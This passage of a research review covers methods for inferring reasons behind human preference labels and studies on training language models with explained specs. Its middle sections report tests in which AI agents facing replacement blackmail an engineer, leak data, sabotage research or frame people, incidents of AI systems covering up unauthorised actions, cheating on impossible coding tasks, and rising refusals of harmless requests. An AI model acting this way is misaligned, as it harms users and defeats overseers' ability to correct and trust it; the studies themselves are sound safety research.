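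Ellis then added two concepts that were not in the data, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and tested them on 16 new participants without refitting the prior. The model correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two batches. It predicted four batches for the second, and people needed three. This is direct evidence that a prior fitted to some human judgements can predict others, but the test covered only two concepts and used the same shapes and task as before.

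Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, extended the approach to learning from one example at a time. Their model keeps a small set of rules, each written in both English and code, and uses a language model to revise them whenever a new example arrives. They tested it on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Even when limited to five proposals, it predicted which rules people would find hard more accurately than an earlier specialised model that searched up to 500,000 programs per example.

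Their model also reproduces the effect of order on the rules people infer. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes second to last instead, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. A method for recovering reasons from old labels therefore can't tell which rule a person had in mind if it receives the same seven numbers without their order. Preference datasets rarely include a record of what each rater had seen before.

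Both studies found that a model predicts people less well when it reasons better than they do. When Ellis tuned the prior for correct answers, the model slightly surpassed human accuracy but matched human answers less well. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a game where players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of shapes, and found that extra computation eventually worsened the model's match to people. A prior fitted to human answers therefore helps predict the labels people actually give, including their mistakes. In Christiano's scheme, people instead judge directly which explanations are plausible, so they have a chance to reject a rule that they would follow only by mistake.

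### Principles behind preference data

Comparisons of chatbot answers are messier than number games because nobody set a hidden rule. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for a short list of principles, or constitution, from which a language model can reconstruct people's choices. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. For every comparison, the language model then judges which answer, if either, each principle favours. The program discards principles that favour the rejected answer more often than the chosen one, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. The best of the remaining principles form the constitution.

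The team tested this on human comparisons from AlpacaEval, using 65 to find the principles and another 65 to check them. GPT-4o already agreed well with the human choices, and adding a constitution didn't improve its agreement, so the team reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then matched 66% of the held-out reversed labels with a constitution derived from the reversed labels, compared with 27% without one. This shows that a few principles can carry information about labels that a model would otherwise get wrong, but not that they capture anything subtle, because reversing GPT-4o's ordinary choices would have matched about 73%.

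The judgements a constitution produces also depend on how it is applied and which model applies it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. The other took a majority vote across the principles. Across three datasets and six sets of models, the two methods agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons. Different language models also disagreed about what a single principle meant. When two models both thought a principle applied to a comparison, they gave the same verdict 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% when a model was compared with itself.

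Rewriting weak principles using examples where they had failed raised the agreement between the two methods to 78.4%, but it raised the accuracy of the language model's reconstructed labels only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Clifford and colleagues also report that constitutions with substantially different content can reconstruct the same choices equally well.

These results bear on the term P(y | x, z) in Christiano's score, which depends on who reads z. A principle such as "prefer the more helpful answer" leaves the reader to judge which answer is more helpful. A person applies human judgement, as the scheme intends, but a language model reintroduces its own prior.

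Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the answers instead of from guesses about why one won. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model looks at five pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 held-out pairs, and the team discards descriptions that don't match the feature. Last comes a regression for each feature:

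P(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice after controlling for length. On average over seven datasets, the features together predicted choices with an AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 0.766. A few describable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The team had excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. This method would probably handle those questions badly.

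Every step before the regression works without labels, so a developer can find out what a dataset can reveal before paying anyone to label it. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, for example, the labels can't show whether people like formality. In two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the people labelling had the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers they compared varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed mainly in content.

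### Using recovered reasons in new domains

Preferences recovered from one source may not hold in another. Movva and colleagues measured the same features across datasets and found that several had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected for training assistants. A reward model trained on a mixture would receive contradictory evidence about jokes, with no indication of which setting each example came from.

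Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, deal with this by giving each concept a shared weight and a correction for each domain. A language model first proposes concepts that might explain people's choices, such as clarity or expertise, and then judges which answer in each pair fits each concept better. For concept j, let x_j be 1 if the first answer fits better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. In domain d:

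P(first answer preferred) = σ( Σ_j (b_j + s_j,d) × x_j )

Here b_j is the shared weight and s_j,d is the domain's correction. Suppose clarity has a shared weight of 0.6 and a correction of 0.4 for legal advice. If the first answer is clearer and the two are otherwise equal, the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning in the legal domain. In a domain that was not in its training data, the model can use only the shared weight, and the chance is 65%.

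Training adds two requirements to the usual penalty. The shared weights must predict the choices reasonably well without the corrections, which stops the model from fitting each domain separately and learning nothing it can use in a new one. All weights must also stay small, which drives many of them to zero.

The team collected 800 comparisons from each of eight domains, including food, travel, law and software. They then trained on seven domains and tested on the eighth, for each domain in turn. These are the results for human preferences, where guessing would score 50%:

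| Model | Domains used in training | Domain left out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights only | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Shared weights and corrections | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| The same, with shared weights that must predict alone | 65.5% | 62.9% |

The full model lost 2.6 percentage points on an unseen domain and kept most of its advantage over guessing. However, it was only 0.6 points better there than a model with no corrections. The test was also fairly easy, because five of the eight domains came from Reddit, where upvotes served as the preferences. A model tested on food, for example, had already trained on Reddit data about travel and books. Holding out all of Reddit at once would be more informative.

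*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a recovered reason to decide how a robot should treat objects it has never seen. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag. The robot's learned reward may amount to "pack the paintbrush", which is useless when the next table holds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber.

A language model receives a few of the person's demonstrations, each paired with what a simple controller would have done in the same scene. It outputs the intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". In a new scene, it labels each object as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. The system then treats a relevant object as the matching object from training, and an irrelevant one as a distraction. For example, it treats the clay as a paintbrush, so the original reward function can score the robot's plan without retraining.

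Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward scored the behaviour a person would prefer higher than the alternative. *GIFT* beat the next-best method by 20% on packing a bag and on storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance tended to confuse the paintbrush with a broomstick, and matching them by name confused it with a toothbrush. The same language model without the stated intent also did worse, often because it failed to identify an object as relevant. The improvement therefore didn't come only from the language model's general knowledge.

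In two of the tasks on a real robot arm, with physical objects it had not trained on, *GIFT* favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone among the valuables. But the method depends heavily on how broadly the language model states the intent. The paintbrush demonstration fits "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, and only the first includes clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this breadth varies unpredictably, and that the system doesn't yet detect when it is unsure or ask the person.

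### Whether the recovered reason was the real one

None of these studies shows that a reason recovered from human labels was the reason people had. Findeis et al., Movva et al. and Calderon et al. all say that their methods find features that correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. Some of the experiments come closer than others to showing what people's reasons were.

The clearest check is to plant a reason and see whether the method finds it. Findeis and colleagues made small datasets from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs" and "prefer green over blue color", with ten comparisons for each rule. The constitutions they recovered often corresponded closely to the planted rules. Amin and colleagues also knew the true intent behind their demonstrations, and the intent they inferred was closer to it in wording than a generic statement like "the human prefers to move objects".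 But a generic statement is easy to beat, and a similarity score between sentences might not distinguish art supplies from painting supplies. In both studies the planted reasons were simple and consistent, which people's reasons often aren't.

Some of the Community Alignment raters had explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues compared their features with these explanations, which the method never saw. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. The gap is evidence that the features are related to people's thinking. But a third of explanations matched by chance, and raters' explanations can be wrong, as with the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

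Calderon and colleagues also tested what happened when they told another language model to write answers with the four concepts that weighed most with a particular AI judge in mind. With Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the new answers beat ordinary ones 85.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 65.1% for four random concepts. The recovered concepts evidently influenced the judge, although an instruction to show expertise may also change an answer's length or layout. The team ran this test only on AI judges and reward models, so nobody knows whether people would respond the same way to concepts recovered from their own choices.

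People may not endorse a feature even if it influences their choices. Calderon and colleagues found that clarity, authority and confidence influenced people's choices, but found no influence from accuracy or factuality, which were among the top concepts for GPT-4o. They suggest that ordinary readers on Reddit can tell whether an answer sounds expert but can't easily check whether it is true. If so, these readers may want accurate answers and use confidence as a rough sign of accuracy. A model trained to treat these influences as people's values would learn to sound confident.

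Christiano's scheme has the opposite weakness here. It favors explanations that people find plausible, and people may have flattering beliefs about their own motives. Suppose raters mostly chose answers that agreed with them. The scheme could give "raters preferred the more accurate answer" a much higher prior than "raters preferred to hear that they were right", and it would select the first explanation unless the labels clearly contradicted it. A developer checking the dataset for sycophancy would then miss the problem.

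A feature can strongly predict choices for a reason its description doesn't mention. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so the raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment. Comparisons between answers to a relevant question, such as how to cut a household's emissions, would show whether it had.

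## Teaching a language model the reasons behind its training examples

Many chatbot developers write down how the model should behave and why, so nobody has to recover the reasons afterwards. This document is called a *model spec*, though some developers call it a constitution. They then produce example conversations that follow the spec and train the model to imitate them. But the examples may not convey the reasons. If an example shows the model turning down a request, many rules besides the intended one would have led to the same reply.

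In 2026 several groups published experiments on teaching a model the reasons behind its training examples. In some experiments this greatly reduced misbehaviour in situations unlike those examples, while in others it had little or no effect.

### Documents first, examples second

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* on example conversations then turns it into an assistant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage between these two. Their procedure is as follows:

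1. Write a spec that includes the reasons for the behaviour it asks for.
2. Have a language model write a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the pretrained model to predict these documents, just as it learned to predict ordinary text.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec asks.

Step 3 is meant to change the model's prior. The developer writes an explanation and hopes that, after training on thousands of passages about it, the model will favour that explanation when it learns from the examples. In Christiano's scheme for the husky photographs, people instead judge how plausible an explanation is.

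### Two values from the same cheese preferences

Li and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem. In the training conversations, an assistant says which cheeses it prefers, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and another to a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

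The copies behaved differently on other subjects. The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This difference came from the documents, because the cheese conversations fit both values equally well, just as the X-ray labels fit both the lung rule and the drain rule.

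However, documents full of praise for America might make a model pro-American with no help from the cheese. Li and colleagues checked this with models that read the documents and then trained on general conversations without the cheese preferences. These models showed the intended value less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured how much the documents and the cheese examples achieved together beyond what each achieved alone:

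joint effect = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with the examples, 50% with the documents and 70% with both. The separate gains of 5 and 10 points would raise the rate from 40% to 55%, so the joint effect is the remaining 15 points.

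Across the six models and two values, six of the twelve joint effects were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had a joint effect of 16 points for America and none for affordability, while a Mistral model had 20 points for affordability and none for America. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to recreate some of the original materials, so the individual figures are rough. But the cheese result seems to depend heavily on the model and the value, and in some models the documents alone produced most of the change.

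### Agents that face replacement

The more serious experiment tested *agents*, models that act through tools instead of only answering questions. A model handles a company's email and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The training examples were short conversations with a single question and answer, so the test was unfamiliar in several ways.

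Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation for this experiment. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two open models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat training only | 68% | 54% |
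| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written-out reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The examples in the second row already contained reasons, because the assistant reasoned about the spec before answering. The documents still helped, especially in Qwen2.5. Combining the documents with examples that had no written reasoning also worked better than using examples with reasoning but no documents.

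Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got 3% instead of 5% for Qwen2.5, and 11% instead of 7% for Qwen3. The Qwen2.5 result therefore looks reliable. For Qwen3, the advantage over training on examples alone was only about three percentage points in the retest.

The advantage also depends on how many examples the developer has. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misbehaviour as without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios count only the examples, not the documents. But with the largest number of examples that included reasoning, Qwen3's rate of misbehaviour was close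 to zero whether or not it had been trained on the documents. Either the documents no longer mattered, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

### Rules alone, explained rules and subrules

Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. Some think a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. Others think explanations are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar cases, and that more detailed rules would cover more of them.

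Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the team used the same amount of training data for all three. Both the explanations and the subrules reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests.

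Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify something harmful. For example, an agent might cite a duty to protect the company as grounds for sabotaging its own replacement.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
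| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is what one would expect if the model used the explanations, since a rule is harder to turn against its purpose when the model has also learned that purpose. But the evidence comes from five rules and one family of tests. The team also trained on both documents and examples for each spec, so the comparison doesn't show which made the explanations useful. And since explanations and subrules both helped, a developer has no reason to choose only one. In Jin and colleagues' swimming-pool stories, most people let a child jump in to escape a bee even though the noise defeated the purpose of the rule, which suggests why learning a rule's purpose might not be enough.

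### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic's own models, including Claude Opus 4, had sometimes failed tests of this kind by blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The main measure, the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, started at 22%. The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

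The team first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it refused to do anything unethical. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses discussed the model's values more, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With roughly 85 million tokens of such data instead of 30 million, the rate fell to about 1%.

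A much smaller and less similar dataset did equally well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not the model, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. In one, a security architect at an electricity grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to name a threshold, says operators and regulators should take part in the decision, and asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Nobody in this conversation threatens to shut the model down, and the model has no tools to misuse.

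Training on the advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, where it had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour of the models compared. Training on data similar to the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic had used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer who trains on cases like the tests can therefore leave a problem in place and lose the ability to detect it.

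Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in styles such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories related to blackmail. The team suspects that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

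### Better reasons or better answers?

It is tempting to conclude that the reasons did the work. Kutasov and colleagues' own breakdown of the procedure makes this less certain. They produced the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent a difficult situation for each.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the message.
5. Have Claude answer it, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
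6. Have Claude rewrite the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in front of it.

They then left out one step at a time and trained a model on the result.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the advice data | 22% |
| Advice data without the rewritten answers | 19% |
| Advice data without the improved messages | 2% |
| Full advice data | About 1% |

The answers from step 5 were already advice about dilemmas, written by a capable model with the right instruction, but training on them achieved almost nothing. So neither the choice of topic nor the inclusion of a model's unedited reasoning in the examples is enough.

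It is less clear what the rewriting added. Claude may have given better reasons, recommended different actions, or removed habits that weakened the lesson. Separating these effects would require removing only the reasons while keeping the recommendations and the quality of the writing the same, and Kutasov and colleagues report no such test. Their earlier comparison of the 15% and 3% datasets comes closest, because the model refused the unethical action in both. But the extra instruction may have changed more than the reasoning. In one response written with that instruction, the model plans to record the problem openly and raise it through the proper channels, which is a better action as well as a better explanation.

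Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026), which adapts both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash, also suggests that the quality of the training examples matters. Chat examples improved the results on all four of its safety tests, and documents improved the results on most of them. The team advises developers on a budget to reserve their most expensive model for criticising and rewriting the examples.

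The same team found that a set of examples can teach the wrong rule even when each example is good. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so they wrote examples in which it did. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Nearly every example had contained a vague request, so "always ask" fit them as well as "ask when the request is vague". A developer who writes both the examples and the reasons can therefore still create the chest-drain problem. Before training on a batch of examples, the team now has a language model look for patterns that recur across it.

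These results suggest, on a cautious reading, that reasons help when they are part of carefully checked answers that apply the spec to a hard case. None of the experiments shows how much of the benefit would remain if the answers were equally careful but gave no reasons.

### A few contrary examples

Real training data contain mistakes, and some of them support a rival to the intended rule. Baines and colleagues studied this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter or choose the cheapest crew. The charter, which never mentions price, requires a crew to have enough skill and fewer than three voyages that week, then gives priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year.

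The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, and another trained on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the right crew under the charter was always the cheapest one too. In later tests where the two rules led to different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This is a much clearer success than the cheese experiment.

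The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted what each copy had read. The first copy now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

For the first copy, this is close to what a sensible learner should do. After the change, "choose the cheapest" fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 8,028. As with the husky photographs, a better fit can outweigh a strong prior, so a developer can't rely on the documents to correct biased examples. If raters consistently reward flattery, for instance, a spec against flattery may have little effect.

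The documents helped more in the test where agents face replacement. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time with training on the documents and 65% without it. When 20% did, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, about its starting rate. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples contradicted the spec.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that were covered in its training documents but missing from its fine-tuning examples. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank in both models when the team also removed worked examples of the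 two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

In a second setting, the models were given text about an invented programming language, "Python 4", and then fine-tuned on programs that used only some of its rules. As fine-tuning went on, they became less likely to use the other rules, apparently because training on some rules weakened the others. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other rules fell from 75% to 50%.

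The spec in these experiments was mostly a list of rules, so when the examples left out a clause, the model could not work it out from the reasons for the others. Explained rules might transfer better. But real specs also contain arbitrary rules, which developers will have to demonstrate.

The copy that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time endorsed it about equally often in conversation, so asking the model what it believes would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, Google DeepMind found that its models could list the intended traits before they reliably acted on them. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models with better knowledge of the constitution tended to blackmail less, so knowledge of a spec is some evidence of how a model will behave. But the models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?"

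### OpenAI's negative result

The strongest evidence against the method comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers took a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini and trained it on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens. These documents, such as stories, news reports and lectures, described AIs that had a chance to misbehave but chose not to, and explained why. The researchers trained a second copy on documents about AIs that chose to misbehave, and a third on neither kind. All three were then trained to reason through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

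The three copies scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but not in more realistic conversations. There, both copies that had read documents did at least as well as the third, and the copy that had read about bad choices beat the one that had read about good ones on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests as agents, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily later.

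The table sets this design beside the two from Anthropic.

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | The model's spec and its reasons | Claude's constitution, and stories of AIs behaving well | Fictional AIs that choose well, with reasons |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | Up to about 350 million | About 340 million |
| Later training | Examples that follow the spec | General chat examples, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Rewards for solving maths, coding and reasoning problems |
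| Misbehaviour as an agent | Fell sharply | Fell sharply | No consistent change |

Too little data seems unlikely to be the main explanation. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens might be too few, but Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement after only 14 million tokens of stories. Their result also suggests that fiction about other AIs can help.

The later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model had no training in applying them. In Li and colleagues' agent tests, documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents with examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but they rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the effect of the documents, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers.

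The invented trading world offers some support for this explanation. When Baines and colleagues taught a Gemma 4 model the assignments through imitation, having already read about the charter raised the model's use of it by 34 percentage points. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the increase was 8 points. In a version with written reasoning, the model often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

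The choice of tests could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on blackmail and similar schemes. OpenAI used a much wider range of tests, and its blackmail test was one of the few where the model trained on text about good choices clearly did better than the one trained on text about bad choices. The results of the three studies may differ less on blackmail than on other behaviour.

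In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This is a judgement in a planning document, not an experimental result, but it appeared seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Lindsey had seen how later models behaved outside a handful of tests.

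### Rewarding good behaviour in many situations

Another approach is to reward the intended behaviour in many situations, without first giving the model a text about the reasons. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering.

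Each conversation came with its own marking criteria. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good answer plainly retracts the claim, invents no new citations and separates the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on ulcerative colitis. The criteria include many of the reasons a person would give for preferring one answer, but the model receives only a score based on them.

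The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

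The conversations alone didn't produce this result. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept them but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, the model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas with the original criteria it improved on seven. This comparison kept the situations the same and changed what the training favoured, which nobody has yet done with Anthropic's advice data.

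One explanation for the broad improvement is that varied examples rule out unintended rules that would fit a narrower set. A shortcut that earns a high score in medical conversations will often fail in legal or engineering ones. Kutasov and colleagues also saw a small benefit from variety when they added tool descriptions to their safety training, even though the tools were useless for the task.

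But the range of subjects can't be the whole explanation, because Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with extra conversations about health only, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests. On impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. They hypothesize that many kinds of good behaviour depend on a few general tendencies, such as honesty, which training in any one field can strengthen. This would be the reverse of a known effect in which models trained to write insecure code start to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

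Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. The extra refusals don't explain the main result, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only cases that both models answered. Still, almost twice as many refusals is a real drawback for users with harmless questions, and a model could also do well on many safety tests by following a different rule, "refuse when in doubt".

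The experiment that came closest to testing whether a model matches human judgement in an unfamiliar field left health and science out of the added conversations, so none of the added rewards were for good behaviour in medicine. The model still improved on health and mental-health tests, including some that used criteria written by physicians. However, the ordinary 95% of its training may have included medical questions, so the subject wasn't necessarily new to it.

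## Recognising unfamiliar cases and asking a person

Some later cases will fall outside a developer's explanations of a set of labels, however careful those explanations are. A model that recognises such a case can pass it to a person instead of giving an answer that may be wrong without warning. To do this, the model needs some sign that its rule may not apply, and a way to decide when a question is worth a person's time.

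### Unusual inputs and disagreeing rules

One way to recognise an unfamiliar case is to fit a statistical model to the training inputs, without their labels, and flag any new input to which the model gives a low probability. Another is to keep several rules that fit the labels, perhaps from DivDis or ACE, and flag any case on which they give different answers.

Suppose the invented hospital buys a scanner that produces darker X-rays. Every new picture is unusual, but the lung rule and the drain rule still give the same answer for a patient who has both a collapsed lung and a drain, so a radiologist who checked all of these pictures would mostly be wasting time. A check for unusual inputs could easily miss an X-ray of a drain beside a healthy lung, because hundreds of training pictures showed drains and hundreds showed healthy lungs, but the two rules give different answers for it.

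Disagreement between plausible rules matters more for judgement than how unusual a case is, because it depends on what could change the answer. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay about the Alignment Research Center's vault problem, includes an example in which a surgical robot considers a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. The change is equally unusual in both cases, but people care about it only in the dog's. "Its organs are in working order" and "it will go on living" are both plausible rules for a healthy dog, and they disagree about the mirrored one.

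Checking for disagreement fails when every rule on the list relies on the same shortcut, as retrained copies of a network often do. So it makes sense to check for unusual inputs too, although this check can also miss cases. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a model of face pictures can assign a high probability to images that look nothing like faces, as long as they contain little noise.

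### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the lung rule has a 90% probability of being right and the drain rule has 10%. Missing a collapsed lung carries a loss of 100 units, a false alarm 10, and asking a radiologist 2. For now, assume the radiologist is always right.

| X-ray | Action | Cost if the lung rule is right | Cost if the drain rule is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
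| Healthy lung, drain | Label it "normal" | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy lung, drain | Label it "collapsed" | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Healthy lung, drain | Ask | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Label it "normal" | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Label it "collapsed" | 0 | 10 | **1** |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expected loss weights the loss from each outcome by its probability, so labelling the first X-ray "collapsed" has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The model should refer the first X-ray to a person and label the second "collapsed" itself. Its uncertainty about the rules is the same in both cases, but a wrong label on the second would probably be only a false alarm.

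More generally, let q be the probability that the right label is "collapsed". The expected loss is 100q for guessing "normal", 10(1 − q) for guessing "collapsed", and 2 for asking, so asking has the lowest expected loss when q is between 2% and 80%. A model that simply asks when it is less than 90% sure would label an X-ray "normal" at q = 5%, where it should ask, and would ask at q = 85%, where it should answer "collapsed".

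If radiologists are wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking about the first X-ray rises from 2 to 2.95, still much less than 9. An answer can also be useful for later cases. If ten X-rays like the second one are waiting, guessing on all of them gives a total expected loss of 10, while one reliable answer would show which of the two rules is right and settle all ten for a loss of 2.

### Acting on the worst case

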